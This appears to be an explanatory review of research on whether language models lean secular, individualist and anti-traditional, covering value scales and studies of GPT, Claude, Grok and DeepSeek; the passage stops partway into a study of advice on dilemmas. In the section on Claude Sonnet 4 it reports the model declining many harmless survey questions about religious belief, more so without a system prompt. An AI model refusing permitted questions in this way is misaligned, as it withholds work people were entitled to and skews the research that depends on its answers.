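# Do Language Models Favor Disruption and Individualism over Tradition?

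## The claim, its parts and the scales that measure them

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by predicting it one word or word fragment at a time. Researchers have given these models the questionnaires that social scientists use to compare values across nations, and have also asked them for advice about family, work and faith. The models' answers are often more secular and more individualist than those of most people in the world. These findings accompany a broader claim that the models systematically favor disruption and individualism over tradition.

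Suppose an eldest daughter asks a chatbot whether she should accept a good job with a company in another country. Her parents are growing frail, her religion makes caring for them a duty, and her father has told her to stay.

A reply that advises her to go could reflect several different preferences. It could put her career ahead of her family's needs when the two conflict, ignore her religion, favor the move because a new country would be an adventure, or give her father's instruction no weight because she is an adult. The recommendation alone doesn't reveal much about these preferences. One reply might advise her to go because the salary would pay for a nurse, which is a family-minded reason. Another might advise her to stay, but only if she really wants to, which gives the traditional answer while letting her own wishes decide.

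The claim therefore has four parts:

- **Secular values:** giving religion little weight in deciding what is right or important.
- **Individualism:** putting a person's own goals ahead of the obligations of family and group when the two conflict. Collectivism is the reverse.
- **Novelty-seeking:** preferring the new option to the established one because it is new.
- **Resistance to authority:** giving little weight to what parents, bosses, clergy or governments command.

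"Disruption" roughly covers novelty-seeking and resistance to authority. "Tradition" is a plausible opposite of all four, which is probably why the claim sounds like one claim.

People often have some of these traits without the others. An official in an atheist state may never have prayed and still carry out every order. A pastor who goes to prison for defying a dictator resists authority because of religion. A man who puts his uncles' savings into a risky new business, hires his cousins and expects to support them all is seeking novelty on his family's behalf. The same can be true of whole societies. *Changing Mass Priorities* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2010) argues that industrialization brought secularization together with bureaucracy, hierarchy and centralized authority, and that the emphasis on individual autonomy came only with the postindustrial economy. If that is right, it is ordinary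 to be both secular and obedient, and a model's secular answers are not enough to show that it urges daughters to defy their fathers.

### The scales

Most comparisons between models and people draw on the World Values Survey (WVS), which research teams have repeated since 1981. They interview representative samples face to face, asking about 250 questions. According to *World Values Survey*, a page on the project by Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies, they have covered 97 countries with almost 90 percent of the world's population. Most studies of models use Wave 7, which ran from 2017 to 2022.

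Inglehart and Welzel reduce much of this to two axes. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Inglehart's values* lists the exact questions, five for each axis.

The *traditional versus secular-rational* axis uses these:

- how important God is in the respondent's life, from 1 to 10
- whether abortion can be justified
- how proud the respondent is of their nationality
- whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing
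- which qualities children should learn at home, with obedience and religious faith counting toward one end and independence and perseverance toward the other

The *survival versus self-expression* axis uses these:

- how happy the respondent is
- whether they have signed a petition or might do so
- whether homosexuality can be justified
- whether most people can be trusted
- whether order and stable prices matter more than free speech and a say in government

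None of the ten questions covers what a grown child owes a parent or whether the respondent likes new things. Descriptions of the axes do mention family duty, but not always on the same axis. *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) places strong parent-child ties on the first axis, as a mark of a traditional society. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes the second axis as measuring how far people plan their lives free of obligations to kin. A researcher who uses a model's position on this map to infer how it would advise the eldest daughter is relying on an association between countries rather than on answers about family duty.

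That association weakens when the respondents are individuals. Inglehart and Welzel report that the two axes accounted for over half of the variation between countries in survey data from 43 societies. In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) rebuilt the map from individual answers to the ten items, and the two main components explained 39 percent of the variation. (The two analyses used different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough.) Their model landed in the secular and self-expression quarter of the map when given no persona to imitate. But a position is an average over items, so a model that rated God unimportant and abortion justifiable could land well toward the secular end while also answering that more respect for authority would be a good thing.

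Geert Hofstede's scales come from workplace data he collected as a psychologist at IBM between 1967 and 1973, covering over 100,000 people in 50 countries and three regions, according to UNC's *Hofstede's Cultural Attitudes Research*. Two of his dimensions matter here. *Individualism* is the extent to which people feel independent, rather than interdependent as members of a larger whole. *Power distance* is the extent to which the less powerful members of an institution accept and expect that power is unequal. *The 6D model of national culture*, on Hofstede's site, includes the family as one such institution. It also distinguishes individualism from egoism and explains that collectivism means knowing one's place rather than being close. The eldest daughter could accept her place as the one who looks after the old and still argue with her father as an equal, which would make her collectivist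 with low power distance.

Shalom Schwartz's theory starts from what motivates individuals. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines ten values and arranges them in a circle, so that neighbors share a motive and values on opposite sides conflict. Starting at one point and going round, they are:

1. universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature)
2. benevolence (the welfare of those close to oneself)
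3. tradition (respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion)
4. conformity (restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social expectations)
5. security (safety, harmony and stability)
6. power (status and control over people and resources)
7. achievement (success by social standards)
8. hedonism (pleasure)
9. stimulation (excitement, novelty and challenge)
10. self-direction (independent thought and action)

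Self-direction and stimulation together make up *openness to change*. Its opposite is *conservation*, which combines security, conformity and tradition. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 nations. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues later divided the same circle into 19 values in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*.

This scale is the most useful for the present claim because it separates values that the others combine. Conformity is submission to people one deals with, such as parents, teachers and bosses, whose expectations may change. Tradition is submission to religious and cultural customs fixed in the past. Telling the daughter to decide for herself expresses self-direction, while persuading her with the prospect of adventure expresses stimulation. A study that reports only "openness to change" loses that difference. Care for one's parents can fall under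 benevolence, which belongs to neither openness nor conservation. A model could therefore rank benevolence near the top and tradition near the bottom, and its advice would then show concern for the parents but give little weight to the rule that the eldest must stay.

Moral foundations theory, which psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham helped develop, traces moral judgments to a few kinds of intuition. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, presents its current questionnaire. WEIRD stands for the Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic populations that psychologists have studied most. Three of the theory's six foundations bear on tradition. *Loyalty* concerns cooperating with one's own group and competing with others. *Purity* concerns avoiding contamination of the body and spirit. *Authority* covers both deference to legitimate authorities and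 the defense of traditions, so a low authority score doesn't show whether a model gives little weight to deference or to tradition.

The theory's proponents call these three the "binding" foundations and contrast them with care and fairness, which protect individuals. That grouping varies by country. In an earlier comparison that Atari and colleagues describe, Americans' answers formed two disconnected clusters, one for care and fairness and one for loyalty, authority and purity, while Iranians' answers formed a single dense network. The view that respect for authority, religion and group loyalty belong together, in opposition to concern for individuals, may partly reflect how Americans answer.

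| Part of the claim | Scales that can test it | Where they fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Secular values | WVS items on God and abortion; the tradition value; purity | The tradition value includes customs that have nothing to do with religion |
| Individualism | Hofstede's individualism; the survival versus self-expression axis; loyalty | The WVS map has no item on duties to parents |
| Novelty-seeking | The stimulation value | Neither the WVS map nor moral foundations theory measures it |
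| Resistance to authority | WVS item on respect for authority; power distance; conformity; the authority foundation | Most items ask about authority in general, and people often defer to one authority and defy another |

### What "favors" means for a language model

*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) outlines the two stages in which a developer makes a language model. In *pretraining*, the model processes an enormous body of books, articles and websites and learns to predict each next word, or piece of a word, from the text before it. The result is a program that continues text. In *post-training*, the developer trains it further on a smaller set of examples that people have annotated, or on people's judgments of its outputs, so that it becomes an assistant that follows instructions and behaves as the developer wants.

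The finished model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The software often draws at random from those probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs. "Favors" here means a pattern across many answers and doesn't imply that the model believes anything. Ye and colleagues similarly use a model's "values" or "personality" to mean systematic patterns of response, and make no claim about an underlying psychological state.

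The pattern has causes inside the network. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, took 26,334 opening messages relevant to Schwartz's values from real chatbot conversations and generated replies with several open models. For each value, they averaged the model's internal activity over replies that expressed it and subtracted the average over replies that did not. The result is a direction in the model's internal state. Pushing the model along that direction changed its answers to Schwartz's questionnaire, including in languages other than the English used to derive it. The experiment doesn't address whether what it changed inside the model should be called a belief.

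Han and colleagues also compared the values a model expresses without instruction and those it expresses when instructed to, and found that the two rely on partly different mechanisms. The claim about tradition is mainly about the model's *default*, meaning what it says when neither the user nor the company deploying it has told it which values to apply. From here on, *lean* means a tendency to give answers or advice that are more secular, individualist, novelty-seeking or anti-authority than those of a stated human comparison group.

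### Compared with whom

The last words of that definition matter because a score on a psychological test means little without a baseline. For a model used in many countries, the baseline could be the world's population, the population of the user's country, the people who use the model, or a neutral midpoint of the scale. The choice of baseline can change the direction of the lean as well as its size.

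*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), an audit of the advice that three models give on personal dilemmas, shows how far apart the candidates are. It assigns ten countries a score from WVS data, where 1 is collectivist and 5 is individualist. Nigeria has 1.94, India 2.08, China 2.55, the United States 3.52 and Japan 4.07. Imagine advice that scores 3.5. It is far more individualist than Nigerians are, almost exactly as individualist as Americans, and more collectivist than the Japanese. (Japan in first place is odd, given how often writers use it as the stock example of a collectivist society. It suggests that such scores depend heavily on which survey questions go into them.)

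"The world" is no more definite. The plain average of the ten scores is 2.99, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale. Weighting the countries by population lowers the average to about 2.6, because of India and China. Advice that scored 2.8 would then be more individualist than the weighted average but more collectivist than the midpoint.

The midpoint is not neutral in any deeper sense either. Inglehart and Welzel report that the share of people who call God very important in their lives runs from 98 percent in some countries to 3 percent in others, and people in either group of countries have no obvious reason to accept the number halfway between as impartial. *The 6D model of national culture* states that Hofstede's numbers have no meaning on their own and that only the worldwide pattern counts. The World Values Survey association takes a side by describing the drift toward secular and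 self-expressive values as "emancipatory moral progression".

People can't settle whether a model favors individualism over tradition by their own sense of what is normal, because that sense depends on where they live. The Institute for Futures Studies' *Sweden, the extreme country* notes that Swedes' views on God, abortion and homosexuality are extreme by world standards. A model's answer that seems ordinary to a reader in Stockholm could therefore seem radical to one in Lagos.

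The WVS does not sample a model's actual users, though they would be an appealing comparison group. If they are better educated than their compatriots, the benchmark shifts a little, but probably less than it would with a change of country. Inglehart and Welzel found that nationality explains far more of the variation in these values than education does, and that highly educated Americans are closer to less educated Americans than to highly educated Europeans.

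A single country can supply two benchmarks. *Whose Norms?* (2026) separates what respondents in five countries would do themselves from what they judge the norm to be. Brazilians let personal preference prevail in 42.1 percent of answers about their own choices and 30.0 percent of answers about the norm. For Americans, the figures are 22.9 percent for their own choices and 26.8 percent for the norm. Both American figures are lower than the Brazilian ones, although the United States scores 91 on a Hofstede-style individualism index and Brazil scores 38. A model that sided with personal preference 35 percent of the time would be more restrictive than Brazilians are when choosing for themselves, but more permissive than they are when judging the norm.

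## Secular and self-expression values in World Values Survey comparisons

Studies that give models WVS questions mostly find that the answers resemble those of northern Europeans and English speakers much more than those of people in Jordan, Libya or Pakistan. Their findings differ more on how secular the models are. One study also claims that a model's values lie beyond those of every nation surveyed, but this claim depends on comparing the model, a single respondent, with national averages.

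### How a model gets a place on the map

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, put the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map to five of OpenAI's GPT models. Their procedure runs as follows:

1. Ask the model the ten questions and record each answer as a number. For happiness, 1 means very happy and 4 means not at all happy.
2. Standardize each answer: subtract the average human answer to that question, then divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely human answers spread. A ten-point question about God and a four-point question about happiness then use the same unit.
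3. Multiply each standardized answer by a weight and add up the results, using one set of weights for each axis. The weights come from a principal component analysis of human answers, which finds the weighted sums on which people differ most. The model's answers play no part in setting them.
4. Rescale the two sums with the formulas of the World Values Survey Association. The self-expression score is 1.81 times the first sum plus 0.38, and the secular score is 1.61 times the second sum minus 0.01.
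5. Score every human respondent in the same way, average the scores within each country, and measure the straight-line distance from the model to each country.

For a worked example of the last step, Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, gives Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from the company Anthropic, a secular score of 0.438 and a self-expression score of 1.881. Denmark has 0.085 and 1.869. The distance between them is

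√((0.438 − 0.085)² + (1.881 − 1.869)²) = √(0.1246 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.353

Denmark is the nearest of the 90 countries, at a published distance of 0.354 (presumably calculated from unrounded scores), and almost all of that distance comes from secularism. Germany is fifth nearest, at 0.585, mostly because its self-expression score is only 1.298; its secular score of 0.405 nearly matches Claude's. The distance alone therefore doesn't show which axis separates a model from a country, or in which direction.

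Scores from different studies are also on different scales. Tao and colleagues standardize against the spread of individual answers, while Pourdavood uses the spread of country averages, which is narrower because averaging cancels out much of the disagreement within each country. Suppose the average answer to a ten-point question is 4, with a standard deviation of 3 among individuals and 2 among country averages. An answer of 10 then scores 2 by Tao's method and 3 by Pourdavood's. Pourdavood also builds the axes from whichever of his own 55 questions fit them, instead of the standard ten. Claude's score of 1.881 therefore can't go on the same chart as the GPT models' scores.

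### The early GPT studies

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, based their main comparison on the survey variables together rather than on the two axes. They gave GPT the Wave 7 questionnaire and sampled 1,000 answers to each question to approximate a national sample. After cleaning the data, they compared GPT with 94,278 people in 65 nations on 262 variables. Across all of these variables, GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away.

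They also correlated GPT's answers with the average human answers in each nation. The match was weaker for nations culturally more distant from the United States (r = −0.70 across the 49 nations for which they had that distance). It was stronger for nations with a higher United Nations Human Development Index (r = 0.85) and more internet access (r = 0.69). But on two of the components that summarize the differences between nations, GPT was an outlier from every human population, including Western ones.

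In a smaller experiment, Atari and colleagues asked GPT to list ten ways an average person might complete a sentence starting "I am". GPT described the average person much as WEIRD people tend to describe themselves, mostly by personal traits rather than by the family and social roles that are more common elsewhere.

Tao and colleagues told each model that it was "an average human being", or used a near-synonym such as "typical person" or "world citizen". An average human being should land near the middle of the cultural map. GPT-4o landed close to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and 4.10 from Jordan. GPT-3.5-turbo was 0.24 from Sweden and 5.14 from Jordan. These scores describe the models' idea of an ordinary person. They are evidence about a model's default values only if it expresses the same values when it isn't asked to imitate anyone. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test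 it.

All five models leaned toward self-expression, but they were much less consistent on the secular axis. Tao and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o as more secular, GPT-4-turbo as more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 as close to the global average, with no trend over time. GPT-4-turbo's nearest country was nevertheless the Netherlands, which is relatively secular. GPT-4's results alone would not support the conclusion that language models are especially secular.

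Tao and colleagues then tried *cultural prompting*, telling the model to answer as a person from a named country. This brought its answers closer to people's actual answers for 71 to 81 percent of countries, depending on the model. GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But GPT-4o, which had matched Finns almost perfectly when told to answer as an average human, moved 2.43 away from them when told to answer as a Finn.

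### Claude Sonnet 4 on 55 divisive questions

Pourdavood started from 353 WVS questions with published results by country and chose 55 on which the country averages differ widely. The 55 questions cover six areas: what is morally justifiable, gender and family, religion, tolerance of neighbors, political authority, and economics. He gave each question to Claude Sonnet 4 in two forms.

In the survey form, Claude saw the original wording and had to pick the option that best represented its view, without explaining. Pourdavood repeated each question five times. In the advice form, Claude saw a personal dilemma built around the same issue. For example, the question of whether homosexuality is justifiable became a message from a parent whose 19-year-old son has just come out. The grandparents want the parent to call it wrong, and the other parent wants to support the son. A separate instance of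 Claude Sonnet 4 then read each reply, without seeing the dilemma, and placed it on the scale of the original question. A human who rated 40 of the replies agreed closely with the model's ratings (a weighted kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement), which reduces the worry about having a model grade its own replies.

Claude's survey answers correlated most strongly with the averages for Germany (0.861), the Netherlands (0.846) and New Zealand (0.844), and most weakly with those for Libya (0.284), Pakistan (0.289) and Myanmar (0.340). The United States came 14th, at 0.769, so "American values" doesn't quite describe the pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, gave nearly the same answers (r = 0.956).

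Claude had the highest self-expression score, only 0.012 above Denmark's. Its secular score was moderate, similar to those of Protestant European countries.

The secular score is less reliable than the self-expression score because Claude often refused questions about religious belief. It declined 14.9 percent of the survey questions overall, and belief in God, heaven and hell were among the main topics it declined. When Pourdavood removed the system prompt, which had told Claude it was completing a survey, refusals rose to 44.4 percent. Claude's answers barely changed on the 33 questions it answered both with and without the prompt (r = 0.98, with an average shift of 0.21 of a scale point). But the refusals weren't random. Claude readily answered that men do not make better leaders than women, but would not give a view on whether God exists. A human atheist or believer would have answered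 both questions, so nobody can tell which way the missing answers would move the score.

The advice form produced 715 replies: 55 to the plain dilemmas, and 660 to the same dilemmas with an opening sentence naming the country the user was writing from. The twelve countries included Sweden, Japan, Bangladesh, Nigeria and Egypt. Naming the country changed almost nothing. The average shift was 0.108 standard deviations, and no single country produced a statistically significant one. In the 545 cases where Pourdavood could check the direction against human data, the advice stayed at the same point on the scale three times out of four. When it did move, it moved toward the country's own values 60 percent of the time. (Telling a model where the user lives is a weaker instruction than telling it to answer as a person from that country, which may be part of why Tao and colleagues found larger effects.)

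Claude set out several views and leaned toward one in 61.4 percent of replies, gave a clear recommendation in 29.8 percent, and left the matter to the user's own culture or values in only 3.5 percent. Clear recommendations were much more common on gender and family (80.2 percent of replies) than on religion (17.7 percent) or moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia (13.1 percent). A religious user would therefore get a mild lean more often than a clear recommendation, while a user with traditional views about men's and women's roles would usually get a clear recommendation.

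### One respondent against ninety national averages

Pourdavood found that Claude's answer fell outside the range of all 90 country averages on 31 of the 47 questions with at least two usable runs. He concludes that Claude holds positions that no human population holds.

A single answer is not directly comparable to a country average. One survey question asks whether respondents would object to having drug addicts as neighbors, with 1 for people who would object and 2 for people who would not. Country averages range from 1.01 to 1.64, so Claude's answer of 2 is above all of them. But an average of 1.64 means that 64 percent of people in the most tolerant country also answered 2. Everyone else in the survey answered 1, which is below the lowest average, so every respondent's answer falls outside the range of country averages, as Claude's does.

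All eight questions about neighbors have this form, and Claude gave the tolerant answer to each. Figures for one of them, from Equaldex's *Acceptance of homosexuals as neighbors*, show how little the test can mean. In the WVS of 2017 to 2022, 97.48 percent of Danes did not list homosexuals as unwanted neighbors. A model that gives the same answer as 97 out of 100 Danes still lies beyond Denmark's average, because that average includes the few who answered differently.

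On longer scales, the average gives a range for the share rather than an exact figure. For example, the statement that men make better political leaders has a four-point scale, where 4 is the strongest disagreement. Claude answered 4, and the highest country average is 3.69. The share of people in that country who answered 4, *p*, would be smallest if everyone else had answered 3. In that case 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3.69, so *p* is at least 69 percent. The share would be largest, at 90 percent, if everyone else had answered 1. The same arithmetic works for the other questions that Pourdavood presents as examples.

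| Question and scale | Claude's answer | Nearest country average | Share in that country giving Claude's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents beating children is justifiable (1–10) | 1 | 1.23 | 77 to 97% |
| Women's equal rights are essential to democracy (1–11) | 11 | 10.74 | 74 to 97% |
| Men make better political leaders (1–4) | 4 | 3.69 | 69 to 90% |
| Drug addicts as neighbors (1–2) | 2 | 1.64 | 64% |
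| The death penalty is justifiable (1–10) | 1 | 1.67 | 33 to 93% |
| Homosexual couples are as good parents (1–5) | 1 | 1.75 | 25 to 81% |
| Homosexuality is justifiable (1–10) | 10 | 9.02 | 2 to 89% |
| Sex before marriage is justifiable (1–10) | 10 | 8.83 | 0 to 87% |
| Army takeover is essential to democracy (1–11) | 1 | 2.87 | 0 to 81% |
| Incomes should be more equal (1–10) | 2 | 4.37 | 0 to 70% |

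In the first four rows, Claude gave the same answer as most people in the nearest country. For the other rows, we can't tell from the averages whether it did. For homosexuality, an average of 9.02 could mean that nearly everyone answered 9 or that a large majority answered 10. The second seems more likely, since it would be strange for a country to have no strong opponents, but this is a guess.

Claude's answer to the question about incomes is more likely to be truly extreme. Its answer of 2 isn't at the end of the scale, and a country could average 2 without unanimity, but none comes near it. But that question has nothing to do with religion or tradition, and the ones about the death penalty and army rule don't directly concern them either. Some of the 31 are evidence that Claude's answers are egalitarian or opposed to violence, and a religious pacifist might give the same answers.

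The statistical test behind the claim doesn't fix the problem with the comparison. Pourdavood computed a confidence interval for each answer by resampling Claude's five runs. On 40 of the 47 questions, all five runs gave the same answer, so the interval had no width. This shows that Claude would give the same answer if asked again. A Dane with firm opinions could also give the same answer five times in a row, which would produce an equally narrow interval.

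The self-expression score has the same weakness. Denmark's 1.869 is an average over Danes, so about half of them score above it unless their scores are very lopsided. Claude, at 1.881, is about as self-expressive as an ordinary Dane.

Two points favor Pourdavood's reading. First, Claude's answers are more uniform than any nation's. If a million people each asked a different Dane whether homosexuality is justifiable, they would hear a range of answers, including some firm noes, whereas if they all asked Claude in the survey form, they would all hear 10. This uniformity matters because so many people can consult the same chatbot, though it isn't the same as holding a view that no population holds. Second, the shares in the table cover one question at a time. Most Swedes might match Claude on any given question while very few match it on all 31. Checking this would require complete questionnaires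 from individuals, but Pourdavood's human data consist of country totals for each question.

The advice is also less extreme than the survey answers. On the ten-point questions, the grading model never scored a reply above 9. Advice scored at 9 on homosexuality would fall just inside the human range, which ends at 9.02. Pourdavood suggests that the grader may have avoided the ends of the scale, but advice to a worried parent may also be more moderate than a survey answer.

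The choice of questions also affects the result. Pourdavood chose questions on which countries disagree, because a question on which they all agree, such as the importance of family, can't show which country a model resembles. That makes sense for ranking countries by similarity, but it means that "31 of 47" applies only to divisive questions. If Claude fell inside the human range on every question he left out, the share for the full 353 would be 9 percent, but he didn't test those questions, so the true share could be much higher. He also sorted the questions into areas that correspond to principles in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of the values it trains the model toward. He suspects that principles such as choosing the least discriminatory response push answers to the ends of the scale. A selection built around those principles is likely to find more endpoint answers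 than a random one would.

The resemblance to Western countries doesn't depend on selecting divisive questions. Atari and colleagues kept 262 variables without selecting them this way, and GPT's answers were still closest to those from the United States.

### Comparing models with individual people

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compare models with individual respondents instead of national averages. They used the European Social Survey, which interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek 47 of the survey's questions about values and opinions. They asked each model each question 20 times in English and used its most common answer.

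The agreement score for a question is 1 − d/n, where d is the gap between the person's answer and the model's, and n is the number of options. If a person answers 7 on a ten-point scale and the model answers 10, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The average over all questions ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7.

The scoring favors cautious answers, which may explain some of Claude's apparently good result. If people spread their answers evenly over a ten-point scale, a model that always answered 5 would score 0.75, and a model that always answered 10 would score 0.55. Wightman and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.7 tends to answer at the midpoint. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, answered at the ends of the scale. The questions and instructions differ, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic's newer models have milder values, but it does make it risky to treat Sonnet 4's extreme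 answers as a fixed trait of Claude.

The differences between groups are more informative than the overall level of agreement. Models agreed most with Swedes and least with Bulgarians. They agreed more with people who were richer, better educated or not religious. Among religious groups, agreement was highest with Protestants and lowest with Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions on gender equality and same-sex couples may account for much of the religious gap. Among types of residence, models agreed most with people living on farms or in the countryside, which does not fit a metropolitan bias.

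These gaps are consistent but small. Sweden and Bulgaria differ by 0.0896, less than one point per question on a ten-point scale. Wightman and colleagues also dropped eight questions that at least one model wouldn't answer, many of them controversial, so their selection probably understates the differences, while Pourdavood's exaggerates them.

A person's country alone explained between 7.3 and 27.8 percent of the variation in agreement, depending on the model. Adding 15 personal characteristics, including education, income and religion, raised the highest figure to 42.8 percent, which still left more than half of the variation among Europeans unexplained. GPT-4o's distance of 0.20 from Finland means that it is close to the Finnish average, but individual Finns vary widely around that average.

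Wightman and colleagues raise two further doubts about the WVS. The survey is so old and famous that models have probably seen its questions, its results and even published reports on how models answer it. They also cite Alemán and Woods (2016), who found that its value scales don't measure the same thing everywhere and cautioned against using them for comparisons outside rich postindustrial democracies. If that is right, the distances from models to Jordan or Ghana, which are the largest on the map, are also the least trustworthy. The gap surely exists, but its exact size is too uncertain for the difference between 4.10 and 3.95 to matter much.

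### Twenty-five models from competing laboratories

In June 2026 The Economist published a test of 25 models under the headline "AI models' values are very different from most people's". Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post with long extracts, describes the resulting map. Most models were in the secular, self-expressive quarter of the map, generally further out on both axes than the countries there. The exception was Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which was high on self-expression but more traditional than nearly every country.

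*AI Worldviews* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, R1 and V4 Flash, lay at opposite ends of the secular axis, while R1's position was nearly identical to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The two models furthest toward self-expression were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and the Chinese Qwen 3.6 Flash. A model's developer and country of origin are thus poor predictors of its position. Similarly, *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with people from both countries and found that American values persisted in the Chinese models.

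Grok's position on the map doesn't mean it is conservative in general. The Economist also gave the models questions from a regular poll of American voters, and Grok was as liberal on social issues as the other models, except for another DeepSeek model, V3.2, which was the only socially conservative one. Grok's two results are compatible because the WVS axis averages answers to questions on different subjects. Answers about God and national pride alone could move a model most of the way to the traditional end. Why Evolution Is True interprets Grok's position as a sign that it is softer on religion, which may be right, but a position on the axis can't show this.

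The Economist also tested Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931, and its answers were more thoroughly traditional. Talkie answered that God was extremely important and that it was very proud to be British, and its answers favored law and order more than those of any of the 25 modern models.

Grok and the two DeepSeek models follow the same pattern as the GPT models of 2020 to 2024. Nearly every model tested, across developers, leans toward self-expression values, while secularism varies from one model to the next, sometimes within one company. Claude Sonnet 4 also fits this pattern, with the highest self-expression score on Pourdavood's map and a secular score close to Germany's. "Secular and self-expressive" fairly describes the typical model, but Grok is self-expressive without being secular.

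## Individualism in advice about family and marriage

A model's self-expression score is weak evidence of how it would advise a daughter whose parents need her. Two studies test advice more directly. In one, three models mostly put the user's own wishes ahead of the family's, especially on marriage and women's work. In the other, 17 models preferred answers written to represent Nordic countries, but often justified their choices by appealing to the group. The first study also reports how much more individualist the advice is than the people of ten countries, but those figures are unreliable because most of the survey questions behind them have little to do with the dilemmas.

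### Individualism, selfishness and autonomy

Individualism gives a person's own goals priority over the claims of family or group, but those goals needn't be selfish. A son who defies his parents and leaves the family shop to nurse refugees makes an individualist choice, but not a selfish one. A man who stays in his parents' house because he expects to inherit it is acting selfishly, even if his relatives consider him devoted. Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues built an index of individualism for 102 countries and territories and found that more individualist societies were not more selfish or competitive (*Individualism–Collectivism*, 2025).

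Self-expression is harder to separate from individualism, because countries that are high in one tend to be high in the other. Inglehart and Oyserman (2004) argue that they are the same dimension of difference between cultures. Akaliyski and colleagues' index also combines personal freedom with tolerance and equality. But a single piece of advice can support one without the other. For example, a model could answer that homosexuality is fully justifiable and still advise a gay man to turn down a job abroad and look after his father.

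Advice can respect a user's autonomy without being individualist, because autonomy concerns who makes the decision and individualism concerns what should count most in making it. A priest who tells a woman that the choice is hers, and that she owes it to her mother to stay, respects her autonomy and gives collectivist advice. A chatbot usually hears from one person about a decision that is legally hers, so its role calls for some deference to her judgment. A scoring method that counts "it's up to you" as individualist will therefore label almost all chatbot advice individualist.

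### Warmth and duty

Psychologists had trouble measuring collectivism in people long before anyone tried to measure it in language models. Talhelm, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course*, describe a review of 76 studies that found no reliable difference in collectivism between East Asia and the West. They attribute this to the usual questionnaires, which mix general warmth toward people with duty within close relationships, such as the duty to care for aging parents at home. ResponseSource's *New study challenges traditional cultural ideas about collectivism* illustrates general warmth with the statement "to me, pleasure is spending time with others".

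Warmth and duty don't always go together. *Westerners are warm fuzzy collectivists, not competitive egoists* (Rutar, 2026) reports the team's results for two statements that people rated from 1 to 7. Americans agreed more than Chinese respondents that their relationships matter more than their own accomplishments (4.6 against 3.7), and agreed less that winning is everything (2.3 against 3.5). Cultural psychologists had overwhelmingly predicted the opposite for both statements.

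Talhelm's team therefore wrote a new scale, "responsibilism", with questions only about concrete duties to family and close friends. They gave it to 12,247 people in 100 countries. According to ResponseSource, Africa and South Asia scored highest, then the rest of Asia, and North America, Europe and Australia scored lowest.

That ranking is only modest support for the scale, since psychologists distrusted the older scales partly because they didn't produce it. The better evidence comes from behavior, because the new scale was a stronger predictor than the older ones of how many people live alone, whether they give blood for relatives or for strangers, and whether they expect a friend to lie for them in court. Talhelm and colleagues accept that there is also evidence for other explanations of the old results. People in some cultures agree with more statements of any kind, and an American who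 calls herself devoted to her family may be comparing herself with other Americans. Downes (2026), in *Defining collectivism as duties in relationships rather than generalized warmth*, objects to loaded terminology, which is fair for a label like "warm fuzzy collectivism" but doesn't affect the findings about behavior.

Researchers still disagree about what they are measuring. *Evidence from 43 countries that disease leaves cultures unchanged in the short-term* calculates collectivism from the qualities people want in children: it adds religious faith and obedience, then subtracts a feeling of responsibility. Talhelm's team would count responsibility, at least toward relatives, on the other side. (The responsible child in the first formula is presumably one who can look after herself.)

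A model that ranked relationships above accomplishments would therefore score as collectivist on many of the older scales, even though Americans give that answer more readily than Chinese people do.

### Early questionnaires

The first tests of individualism in ChatGPT used Hofstede's questionnaire. Jeripity Venkata's *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* describes one from 2023, in which Cao and colleagues asked ChatGPT the 24 questions in five languages and found high individualism in all of them. Rahman and Salam's *CCD-Bench* (2026) reports that CDEval, a 2024 benchmark, found high individualism in GPT-4 but stronger collectivist tendencies in two Chinese models, Baichuan-13B and Qwen-7B.

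Those results are less convincing now, partly because the models are old. Hofstede's country scores, an obvious comparison for such tests, also seem to exaggerate the contrast between East and West. *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes* (Harris, 2025) reports that Akaliyski's team found the scores make English-speaking Western countries look 27 points too individualist and East Asian societies 22 points too collectivist. In addition, a model that endorses independence in general on a questionnaire could still tell a particular user to go home and look after his father.

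### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

Jeripity Venkata tested the advice that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash give on ten personal dilemmas, each ending with "What should I do?" In one, an eldest child with aging parents has a career opportunity in another country. In others, a newly married woman's husband wants her to quit her job, a person's family is already planning an arranged marriage, and an employee is sure their manager has made a harmful mistake.

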